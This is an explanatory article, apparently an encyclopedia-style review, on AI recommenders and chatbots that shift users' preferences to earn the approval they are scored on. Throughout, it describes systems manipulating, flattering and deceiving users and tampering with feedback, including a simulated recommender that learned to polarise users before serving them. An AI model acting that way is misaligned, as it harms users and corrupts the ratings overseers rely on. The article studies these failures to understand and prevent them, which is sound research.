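# AI systems that induce the user approval by which they are judged

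## What does it mean for an AI system to produce the approval it is judged by?

Companies train and assess recommender systems and chatbots partly by how users respond to them. A recommender system picks items for a person, such as the next video or the posts in a feed, from a large stock. A chatbot replies to what a person types. The company collects signs that people like what they get and uses them to adjust the system and to decide whether a new version should replace the old one. Approval means any such sign, such as a click, a rating, a stated preference or a return visit. Engagement is narrower and means measured use, such as clicks and viewing time.

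An AI system can win more approval by serving people better, or by changing people so that they like what it does and sometimes even like having changed. Approval rises either way, so someone who looks only at approval can't tell which happened. Researchers have discussed this problem since at least 2017, first for social media feeds and later for chatbots.

### How approval steers a system

The documentation that X (2026) published with the code for its For You feed gives a plain view of how a recommender chooses. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the reader follows and some from the network at large, and throws out duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then reads the history of what this reader has liked, replied to and shared. For each candidate it estimates the probability that the reader will like it, reply to it, click on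 it, linger over it, or on the other hand mute the author or report the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

The system gives positive weights to likes and shares, and negative weights to blocks and reports. Suppose, as an invented example, that a like is worth 1 and a block is worth −10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a block scores 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones. Whether a post is true or good for the reader affects its score only to the extent that the reader's reactions reflect it.

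The reading history used for the prediction consists largely of reactions to posts that the same system picked earlier. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) concludes from this that a repeated choice may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. Similarly, a chatbot's previous replies may influence a user's next request.

Chatbots get their approval in a different way. A language model first learns to predict text, and then its developer tunes it to answer well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is tuned. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Those signals partly reflect whether users like the answers. Where the ratings come from people's judgements,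 the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People can't rate millions of replies by hand, so developers commonly collect a limited number of human comparisons, train a second model to predict which reply people would prefer, and tune the chatbot using those predictions. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing the system's next action, which here is its next reply.

OpenAI also uses approval to judge a candidate model before release. It gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how much they use the model.

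There are decent reasons to rely on approval this way. Most people can recognise a good reply or a worthwhile video, though nobody knows how to write a formula for one. Approval is also easy to collect, and using it fits the idea that people are the best judges of their own interests. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but the company tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people return to what is useful.

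Companies also know that the cruder signals mislead. In a post titled *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube says it found in 2011 that people often clicked on videos they did not go on to watch. When it added viewing time to its signals in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. Later it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted only time spent on videos rated four or five, and trained a model to predict how the many viewers who never fill in a survey would answer. These better questions would reveal a misleading thumbnail, but not a recommender that had changed what a viewer finds satisfying, since that viewer would sincerely give five stars. YouTube itself does not treat satisfaction as final. It says it does not want to recommend videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though someone may be very satisfied with them.

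### Three ways to gain approval

The first is to give people more of what they already want. A tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match gets the footage and no longer has to click through videos of other fans talking about it.

A system can also mislead or flatter users, leaving their wants unchanged but giving them a false picture of how well it is meeting them. Clickbait works like this, and so does sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or good advice support. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that training on human ratings may lead a language model to win over raters by any available means, including sounding authoritative and hiding information.

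The system can also change what the user wants or values. This is called a preference shift, as distinct from a change in what the user believes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers that can conflict: momentary urges, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's sense of who they are, and abstract values. A system might strengthen an urge for one evening or weaken a commitment held for many years, and the click it receives could look the same in both cases.

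A recent study suggests what such a shift might look like with present chatbots. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had chosen it at first. In a further 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Some of this shift may have come from people correcting a belief, because they had underrated the AI and found it better company than they expected. The choice of partner alone is not enough to distinguish this from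 a change in what people want from a conversation.

Flattery also corrupts user approval as a measure of an AI system. It doesn't change what users want at first, but it often does later. If a chatbot tells a man week after week that he is right in a quarrel with his brother, he first forms a false belief about the quarrel and may eventually stop wanting a relationship with his brother.

An AI system can also influence users without changing how much they approve of it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, contrasts sycophancy, which earns the system better ratings, with influence that altered participants' behaviour without any detected change in how favourably they rated the AI. After talking to an AI that used a set sequence of persuasive techniques, 26.7% of participants reconsidered an earlier ranking, even without personalisation. Steady ratings therefore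 don't show that users are unaffected. But such influence gives a system no advantage when it is competing for ratings, and the problem of self-produced approval concerns influence that does.

### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. It is already unclear which request the assistant should obey, even though it has so far done nothing to cause the second one.

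In the example, the developer has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant could keep encouraging her to eat well, which she finds tiresome, but during training, soothing her worries about her health produced higher satisfaction. So it soothes her and supports a routine of unhealthy meals, setting aside what she first asked for. Alice ends up genuinely satisfied. "Final Alice" eats without guilt and is glad of the influence that got her there, but "initial Alice" might have found the outcome horrifying and called it manipulation.

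The way the assistant calms her matters. If it told her that fast food is harmless, she is misinformed, and learning the truth might bring the worry back. But if she knows the risks as well as before and has stopped minding them, correcting her beliefs would not undo her approval, because it does not rest on a factual mistake. In Kanwal and Tran's terms, her commitment to her health has dissolved and left the urge for a burger unopposed. Carroll and colleagues do not separate these two cases in their formal model of changing preferences, which combines preferences, beliefs and emotions in a single "cognitive state" that determines how a person evaluates what the system does.

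Final Alice not only enjoys her meals but also endorses the change in herself. Endorsement is a person's considered judgement, made after a change in themselves, that the change was good. Philosophers dispute how much such a judgement proves, but the point about measurement does not require settling that dispute.

1. Developers take users' approval as the test of whether a system serves them well.
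2. Whether a user approves depends on what that user wants, believes and feels at the time.
3. The system's own behaviour affects what the user wants, believes and feels.
4. So a system can pass the test by changing the user as well as by serving the user, and passing does not by itself show that it served the user well.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, go further and say it becomes impossible to know whether a system does a good job or has altered its users' preferences so that it appears to. This is true if their approval is the only evidence. A company would have a basis for comparison if it withheld its recommender from a random group of users, or recorded what people said they wanted before they used it.

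The argument also does not show that the outcome was bad for Alice. An assistant that led a careless eater to look after herself would have produced its own approval too, and most people would be grateful for the help. How much this matters in practice depends on how much systems influence their users. If a system barely affects the people who rate it, their ratings are nearly as informative as its developers hope.

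Teachers, restaurants and friends all shape the tastes of the people who judge them. Preferences also shift with age, with hunger and through the mere act of choosing, as Kanwal and Tran document. Training adds a search. It tries many behaviours on many people, or on predictions of how people will react, and keeps whatever raises approval, however it does so.

### Effect, incentive and intention

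Much confusion on this subject comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

A system affects its users if they turn out differently from how they would have without it. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, a baseline in which the system does nothing.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. The system may never act on that incentive, for example because the training data is too limited, the training is too short, or the process settles on a decent strategy and misses a better one. Effects can also occur without an incentive. A language model that imitates internet text can pick up manipulative language from it. Ashton and Franklin describe how a recommender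 that favours popular items makes them more popular, and how people tend to grow fond of what they see often. Tastes then narrow even if nothing in the training rewarded narrowing them.

Intention is a stronger claim still. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to a system when the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They take no position on whether the system has a mind, and they do not absolve its designers of responsibility. One possible test is to change the situation so that the old behaviour no longer influences the user. If the system switches to another behaviour that restores the influence, planning becomes a plausible explanation.

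An AI system can produce the approval it is judged by without anyone at the company wanting users to change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* notes that a bad course can develop even while the user and the system both pursue goals that seem reasonable.

The experiments by Shi and colleagues are evidence that the chatbots drew people away from human company, but they do not show that anyone's training procedure rewarded the chatbots for doing so. In the story about Alice, the assistant had the incentive and produced the effect, and the example does not depend on whether it planned anything.

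### Where the idea came from

*Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) sets out an early version of this idea for social networks. It treats the selection of posts as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a system tries actions and learns which of them bring reward over time. The actions are pieces of content, the reward is whatever the network is meant to maximise, and the state that the system acts on includes an estimate of the user's mental state. Because the user's mind is part of the environment, altering it is one of the ways the system can seek more reward.

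They illustrated this with a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. The owner can ask customers to buy another, or put up advertisements showing people enjoying themselves. A shrewder owner hands out free, heavily salted snacks. The customers become thirsty and really do want the next drink, and only the experienced ones see why. They imagined a feed doing something similar, for instance by disturbing a student's sleep over weeks to sell energy drinks. They thought such strategies could arise "without the intention of the network operator", because learning systems had already found tricks that their makers had not foreseen, such as trapping the opponent in a corner in an Atari boxing game. They argued by analogy and had no experiment showing that a feed had learned to do this.

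The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the Alice example, brought the idea to a wide readership in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks can score higher by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict than by simply showing them what they like to click on, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He presented this as something already happening and counted the resurgence of fascism among its consequences. His reasoning supports the claim that an incentive exists, at least for a system rewarded in training for later clicks as well as the next one. Reasoning alone cannot establish that feeds in use had found this strategy or that they had changed their users' politics.

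## Why does training for approval reward changing the person who approves?

Training reinforces any behaviour that raises approval, including behaviour that changes the person who approves. How strongly it favours such behaviour depends on which version of the person judges the system and how far ahead the system plans.

### Tampering with feedback

Researchers first analysed this kind of problem in software agents that could change their own reward settings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward function a designer intends from the one the designer has installed. In its example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the installed function initially rewards rocks by mistake. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward per rock and per diamond.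 If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both numbers. On certain squares, the agent can also flip the numbers itself. The agent that gets the most reward makes sure both numbers are +1, then pushes in all the rocks and diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues call it feedback tampering when an agent influences the process that trains or updates its reward function. If that process consists of people giving ratings, the agent has to influence those people to tamper with it. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, defines feedback tampering as influencing the users who train a learned reward model.

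The agent needs no ill will to try to change the person who approves. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event raises the reward it observes. They add that a causal diagram can rule out such a goal but can't confirm one. If the diagram shows a path from the agent's actions through the user's scoring to the reward, the agent may have a reason to influence the scoring, but doing so might not raise the reward.

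*REALab* (2020), which describes a simulated environment for studying tampering, applies the idea to a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant makes its user dependent on addictive games, the user's preferences may become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, which would raise the ratings. Russell's argument about predictable clicks has the same structure.

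In the grid, the failure is clear because the user wanted diamonds all along. A person whose preferences change may have no such fixed intention, and then it is unclear what the tampering damaged. Carroll and colleagues built their model for this harder case.

### A model in which the judge can change

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the system takes an action and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. One fixed reward function scores every step. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is its optimisation horizon.

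Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a whole family of them, one for each state of mind the person could be in. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, and it has five parts, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, for instance which videos are on offer.
- Θ (theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, and θ is any one of them.
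- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, given the present s and θ and the action a.
- R(s, a, s′ | θ) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

The model represents influence through T, because the person's next cognitive state depends partly on what the system does, and disagreement through R, because two cognitive states can give the same action different scores. It also lets a person in one cognitive state score what the system does to them in another. For example, a sober man can say what he would like the barman to do when he is drunk, and his answer counts as a score.

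The scores are roughly what a good method for learning preferences would produce if someone applied it to the person in that state of mind. They do not measure what is truly good for the person, and they reflect any biases and passing moods that affected the answers.

A reinforcement learning engineer can include the person's state of mind in the state s and keep a single reward function. But each action still needs a score, and the natural choice is the score given by the person's state of mind at that moment. An engineer who makes this choice has decided, without noticing, that the person's judgement at that moment is the one that counts.

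The person's cognitive state still drifts under the inaction policy introduced earlier. Carroll and colleagues use the term "natural reward evolution" for the probabilities of the different paths it might take. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. If some equally good policy left the person alone, training could settle on that one.

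Inaction is harder to define for a real product than in theory. A social media feed, for example, has to show something. Researchers have compared feeds against reverse chronological order, random recommendations and having no platform at all, and the amount of influence they find depends on which comparison they use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it.

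Original Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100, even for a future in which he has come to believe them. That score is understandable for someone who dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. Converted Bob scores the same content at +100 and would want it even if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues give the payoffs for inaction in a second example, which they describe as mathematically identical. There, the original self scores inaction at +10 and the changed self scores it at −100.

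Suppose the system runs for three steps. The total depends on which Bob does the scoring.

| Who scores the three steps | Conspiracy theories every time | Nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | +30 |
| Original Bob | −300 | +30 |
| Converted Bob | +300 | −300 |

The best policy according to Bob's original cognitive state is never to show him the material, but according to his converted state it is always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

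Most readers will side with original Bob. The second example shows why a formula can't make that choice for them. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she scores at −100 while tired. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores nudges at +100, including those given when she is tired. The payoffs and transitions are the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people would say energised Diana is the better judge, though one could also think that the trainer is paternalistic and that Diana is entitled to her evening on the sofa. A rule based only on payoffs and probabilities has to treat the two cases alike. To protect Bob and still nudge Diana, someone has to judge which changes are acceptable.

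### Real-time reward and final reward

Two rows of the table correspond to objectives that developers already use, or something close to them. In the first, each step gets its score from the person as they are at that step:

maximise the expected value of Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | θₜ)

The sum runs over the steps from t = 0 to H − 1, and θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. It favours converting Bob as soon as the system looks three steps ahead, even though letting the person living through each moment judge it sounds respectful. The first conspiracy theory scores 110 points less than doing nothing, and each later one scores 90 points more. The system is therefore 20 points behind after two steps and 70 ahead after three.

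The second objective is final reward. It has the same form, except that the person's last cognitive state, θ_H, scores every step:

maximise the expected value of Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | θ_H)

People often see things more clearly in hindsight, which is the argument for this objective. But it also rewards converting Bob, even at a horizon of one. If the system shows Bob a single conspiracy theory, he then scores that action at +100, whereas if it does nothing, he scores its inaction at +10. The sum leaves out the original Bob's score of −100 for being shown the theory. The +300 and the +30 in the table also come from different judges, because the system's choice of what to do to Bob determines which Bob assesses it.

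A defender of real-time reward could accept the result. If the numbers are right, Bob has one bad experience and then many good ones, so perhaps he should become a conspiracy theorist. This argument assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on a common scale and can be added together, which philosophers and economists dispute. One might instead say that original Bob should have objected more strongly, in proportion to the number of steps at stake. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the escalation would never end.

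Carroll and colleagues have another example that I find more damaging to the defence than Bob's is, because here the two selves agree.

In a simple example, a person scores each step of being left alone at 5 and each intervention at 0. The first intervention makes them more generous, and they then score being left alone at 25 and a further intervention at 20. Over three steps, a system that intervenes twice and then stops collects 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while one that leaves the person alone collects 15. Yet the person prefers being left alone on either set of scores. Their original scores give 5 for the interventions and 15 for being left alone, and their more generous scores give 65 and 75. Real-time reward still favours intervening, because the first intervention raises the person's later scores by 20 per step.

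### How close real systems come to these objectives

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to using real-time reward. The reward at each step is usually some form of engagement, such as a click, from the user as they are at that moment. Developers often train on stored records, or on simulated users fitted to such records, but the recorded clicks also came from people as they were at the time. A system that maximises the sum of those clicks over many steps maximises real-time reward.

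Most recommenders in use choose each item for its immediate result, an approach Carroll and colleagues call myopic. X's formula scores posts this way. The match with real-time reward therefore applies most directly to newer recommenders that plan over many steps.

For chatbots, training on ratings matches final reward only if each word or word fragment counts as a separate step. A rater judges a reply after reading all of it, so any influence the reply has had on the rater can affect the score for the whole reply. If the whole reply counts as one step, the same training is myopic, since it rewards the model for the next reply and ignores the rest of the conversation. Both descriptions are accurate. Standard training on ratings can reward winning someone over within a reply, but it gives no direct credit for a change that takes fifty conversations. A developer could apply final reward on a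 larger scale by collecting one rating at the end of a long conversation and training on it. Training on the sum of the thumbs-up clicks given along the way would be real-time reward.

These matches rest on simplifications, which Carroll and colleagues set out:

- What the system can observe has to reveal the cognitive state of the person giving feedback. A long viewing history might do this tolerably well. A chatbot's training data usually says little about the paid rater.
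- People in the same cognitive state have to react and change in the same way.
- Training has to cover enough people and situations for the learned scores to hold up in use.
- For chatbots, each rater has to start every comparison from the same state of mind, as though the previous reply had left no trace.

None of these holds exactly. When they fail, the learned reward function mixes the judgements of many people at many moments and matches neither formula. Carroll and colleagues expect such a mixture to reward some undesirable influence too, but they do not prove it.

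Training rewards influence on whoever gives the ratings. When paid raters judge conversations they took no part in, users are affected to the extent that what works on the raters also works on them. Training on users' own thumbs-up clicks rewards influencing users directly.

### Why a long horizon favours influence

Bob's numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward, their Theorem 1. It covers situations with a finite number of states, two possible cognitive states and no chance events, in which one particular action irreversibly changes the person.

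Let *a* be the best long-run average score per step that the system can earn without ever changing the person. If some policy would earn a higher average, *b*, from the changed person, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

The proof compares the policies that leave the person alone with one that does not. This policy takes the quickest route to the point where the change is possible, makes the change and then behaves in whatever way earns *b*. Getting there may be expensive, and the person may hate it, but the cost is fixed. The advantage grows by about *b* − *a* with every further step, so at some point it overtakes the cost:

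(*b* − *a*) × H > fixed cost

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts if the system does nothing. But the system can keep him converted by continuing to show him conspiracy theories, and the arithmetic is then the same. Here *b* is 100, *a* is 10, and the one-time loss is 200, because the first step brings −100 instead of the +100 a converted Bob would have given. Converting him yields more total reward than not converting him once 90 × H exceeds 200, which happens at the third step. If original Bob objected ten times as strongly, at −1,000, the one-time loss would be 1,100 and conversion would yield more from the thirteenth step, ten steps later.

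The theorem's main condition, that the changed person gives higher scores on average, does not seem hard to meet. People can change in many ways, and it would be surprising if none of them made a person easier to please. The user hooked on addictive games and the guilt-free Alice of the earlier example may both meet the condition. But a pupil who learns to enjoy difficult books would meet it too, so the theorem does not show that the rewarded change is bad.

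The result also doesn't show whether a real system would find the policy. "Long enough" could mean three steps or three million, and if the person slowly recovers, the system would have to keep working to maintain the change. The result concerns what the objective rewards when the system optimises it fully, and only experiments can show how close actual training comes to that.

### Would a shorter horizon solve the problem?

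Some researchers have recommended shortening the training horizon to make influence less worthwhile, and this does help. A system trained with a horizon of at most five steps cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten. Even when influence is quick, a short horizon may end before the reward it gains exceeds the reward given up to achieve it. For example, Original Bob is safe under real-time reward at a horizon of one or two.

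A myopic system would not convert Bob to conspiracy theories, but if a friend converted him, it would keep him converted. It would compare +100 for showing him another conspiracy theory with −100 for inaction, so it would keep showing them. In the model, Bob would revert to original Bob if the system left him alone.

Some influence raises approval immediately but lowers it later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response at first, but it disillusions the user, who then responds less well to everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8, while a disillusioned user scores news at 2 and clickbait at 1. A recommender with a horizon of one counts only the next score, so it picks clickbait. A recommender with a horizon of two also counts the score after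 that, so it starts with news, which can bring 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with clickbait brings at most 8 + 2 = 10.

The best plan over those two steps is still to serve news first and clickbait second, because the user's disappointment would come after the last step and so wouldn't count. If the recommender makes a new two-step plan at each step, it carries out only the first step of each plan, so it keeps choosing news. Whether the user ever sees the clickbait can therefore depend on whether the horizon is a fixed endpoint or moves forward with the system.

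YouTube explored longer horizons to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. But a horizon long enough to make clickbait unrewarding might also be long enough for a recommender to learn to form a habit in the user. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical case and say it is an open question whether recommenders in use learn harmful long-term strategies.

There may be no safe horizon in between. In one of their constructed examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, and then 1 point less each step as its effect wears off. At a horizon of one step, the system cannot influence the person. At horizons of two to five steps it can, but influence earns less in total than inaction. Influence earns more at horizons of six to fifteen steps, and less again from sixteen onwards. A developer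 who tested this system at horizons of four and twenty steps would see no problem at either.

A horizon can also be longer than it looks. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, choosing the one with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. The developer deploys it, records how long the sessions last, retrains the predictor on those records and redeploys it. Each new predictor reflects what follows a video, including the recommender's own later picks, and choosing the video with the highest prediction then improves on those picks. This is a standard reinforcement learning method carried out by hand. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, it arrives at the same policy as planning over the whole session. In real services, predictions are poor, audiences change and other software reorders the results. Still,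 the metric a company uses may be a better guide to the horizon than the label "myopic". A company that chooses between versions of a chatbot by how many people come back the next month introduces a month-long horizon in a similar way, though it tries far fewer versions than a training run does.

Short horizons that stop a system from planning a slow manipulation also stop it from planning to teach someone a difficult idea, since that takes many steps and may be tiresome at first.

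### Shifts that nothing rewarded

Users can also change when nothing rewards the system for changing them, as with the recommender that favours popular items, and retraining can reinforce the change. Suppose a myopic news recommender has a reader who clicks on 11% of sensational stories and 10% of dry ones, so it shows mostly sensational stories. If the reader develops a taste for them, they might click on 15% a few months later, and the retrained recommender will favour sensational stories more strongly. The recommender would have made the same first choice if the reader's tastes had been fixed, because no step of its training credited that choice with the later clicks.

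In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues give the example of a single group of users under three recommenders: one that learns by reinforcement learning, one that is myopic, and one that follows a fixed policy. The users' preferences may shift between sensationalised news and dry journalism under any of the three, even the fixed policy, which doesn't learn and so can't have learned to influence anyone.

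Whether such systems have an influence incentive depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. Random actions may well change people in ways that inaction would not. If every optimal policy has that effect, the system has an influence incentive under their definition, even though the change does not increase its reward. Under the narrower definition of Everitt and colleagues, the system has no instrumental goal of changing people, and the change is a side effect.

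Some proposed remedies remove only the narrower kind of incentive. They keep the system from gaining by changing the user and assume that the remaining side effects will be fairly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues stated that assumption formally in 2022, and Carroll and colleagues reported that it failed in their simulated recommender.

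## Have trained systems learned to do this in experiments?

In simulations that reward influencing users, some trained systems have learned to do so. The users in the three main experiments were computer models, and the researchers set some of their reactions in advance. The experiments therefore show that training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does so in real products. The two recommender experiments involved changes in what simulated users liked, while training chatbots on simulated ratings mostly produced flattery and deception.

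### Selection can bring back a long horizon

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner will raise its score by making its users more predictable, as Russell described. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, for example because training counts only the next reward. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stayed the same.

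Their simplest tests leave users out altogether. In one of them, a learner repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice, with these rewards:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the next step's reward. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −½. Because training counts only the immediate reward, the learner should defect, and it fails the test if it cooperates. A learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to change its surroundings so that it earns more later, as a recommender would if it showed someone a dull item today to make them a better customer tomorrow.

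Ordinary learners almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations with frequent replacement, the learners often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same.

The rewards in the table explain how this can happen. A learner that switches to defecting benefits once from its own earlier cooperation, then earns −½ per step. Steady cooperators earn 0, so selection favours them. The learner's own training is based only on the extra half point that defecting earns on the current step. Cooperation emerged even when selection was based on a single step's reward, probably because a learner that is cooperating now was usually cooperating one step earlier and is still receiving the benefit.

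A company that chooses between versions of a chatbot by how many users return may lengthen the chatbot's time horizon in the same way, though in the experiment the effect required many learners and frequent selection.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much reward each action brings, also failed without any selection. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, even though it counted only immediate reward, because it attributed the benefit of its previous choice to its current one. This happened only when the starting point was specially arranged; otherwise, it always learned to defect.

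### A simulated audience that drifts

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender. A small neural network predicts which of ten types of article a visitor will click on, and puts one type at the top of the page. Visitors also come in ten types. They are programmed to always become more interested in a type of article after seeing it at the top, in line with evidence that people find repeated claims more believable. They are also programmed to return more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them.

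Interests and audience therefore drift under any recommender. The experiment tested whether selection, which regularly replaces the least accurate recommenders, increases this drift. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without selection, and ran the comparison 20 times. Selection produced accurate recommenders sooner. It also made visitors' interests change faster and further, and the mix of visitors change faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of visitor.

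If the visitors who are hardest to predict stop coming, accuracy rises without anyone's tastes changing, so some of this is not a preference shift. The drift in interests is a preference shift, but the simulation's rules guaranteed some of it, and selection only added to it. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Among less accurate ones, selection was associated with less drift than ordinary training. The results also depended on the audience changing faster than individual visitors' interests.

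As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves the learners around between copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward to improve its surroundings then has to leave, and the next one gets the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners, although with ten learners and selection at every step it still reached as much as 20%. In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift. They think this is because the copies become different over time, so what works in one no longer works in another. The same difficulty would arise with real users, who differ from the start.

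### A recommender that polarises users and then serves them

In the news simulation, the extra drift came from selection among recommenders. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a single recommender to plan ahead and looked at how it treated individual users. They define user tampering as manipulating people's opinions through recommendations to increase later engagement. To decide whether a recommender does this, they compare it with one that the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the first is exploiting its influence.

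In one simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time, it picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns a point if the user clicks. It observes only how many items it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others. The other simulated users are a moderate left-winger, a centrist, a moderate right-winger and a strong right-winger.

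The simulated users are programmed to polarise. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, their chance of clicking on left-wing items tends to rise, up to 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they stress that their version is greatly simplified.

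They used Q-learning again, but this time the recommender gave future clicks almost as much weight as immediate ones. With left-wing users, it learned a routine in three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing items, and the user's clicks revealed their politics.
2. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, which these users rarely click on.
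3. In the second half it switched to left-wing items, which the user was now more likely to click on.

The recommender treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. It showed centrist items to the centrist user, whom nothing in this simulation could polarise. It also used the same strategy on partisan users whose starting preferences it had not encountered in training.

The calculation is the same as for Bob. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing item instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. If eight such items were enough to push the user to the ceiling, they would lose 2.4 clicks in total, but each left-wing item after that would bring 0.35 more clicks than before, or 5.25 more over fifteen items.

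The recommender's advantage over a sensible alternative is less clear. Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a crude recommender that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because training kept producing the polarising routine even though a safer one would have earned about as many clicks. But the crude recommender's ten random picks include about three from the opposing side, so it also polarised its users a little by accident, and some of its clicks may have come from that.

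The researchers deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. Large recommenders rely on neural-network versions, which have no such guarantee and could settle on a harmless policy. So the experiment shows that polarising people was a winning policy in this small world and that a standard method could find it, but not that a recommender with millions of items would do so.

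Of the three experiments, this one is the clearest example of a system learning to shift preferences, if a higher chance of clicking counts as a changed preference. A real person might click on more left-wing articles just because the last right-wing one made them angry. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also found preference shifts in a simulated recommender, which they built to test a penalty on such shifts.

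### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs up

A chatbot can influence someone in more ways than a system that only chooses between three news sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used ratings from simulated users to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training.

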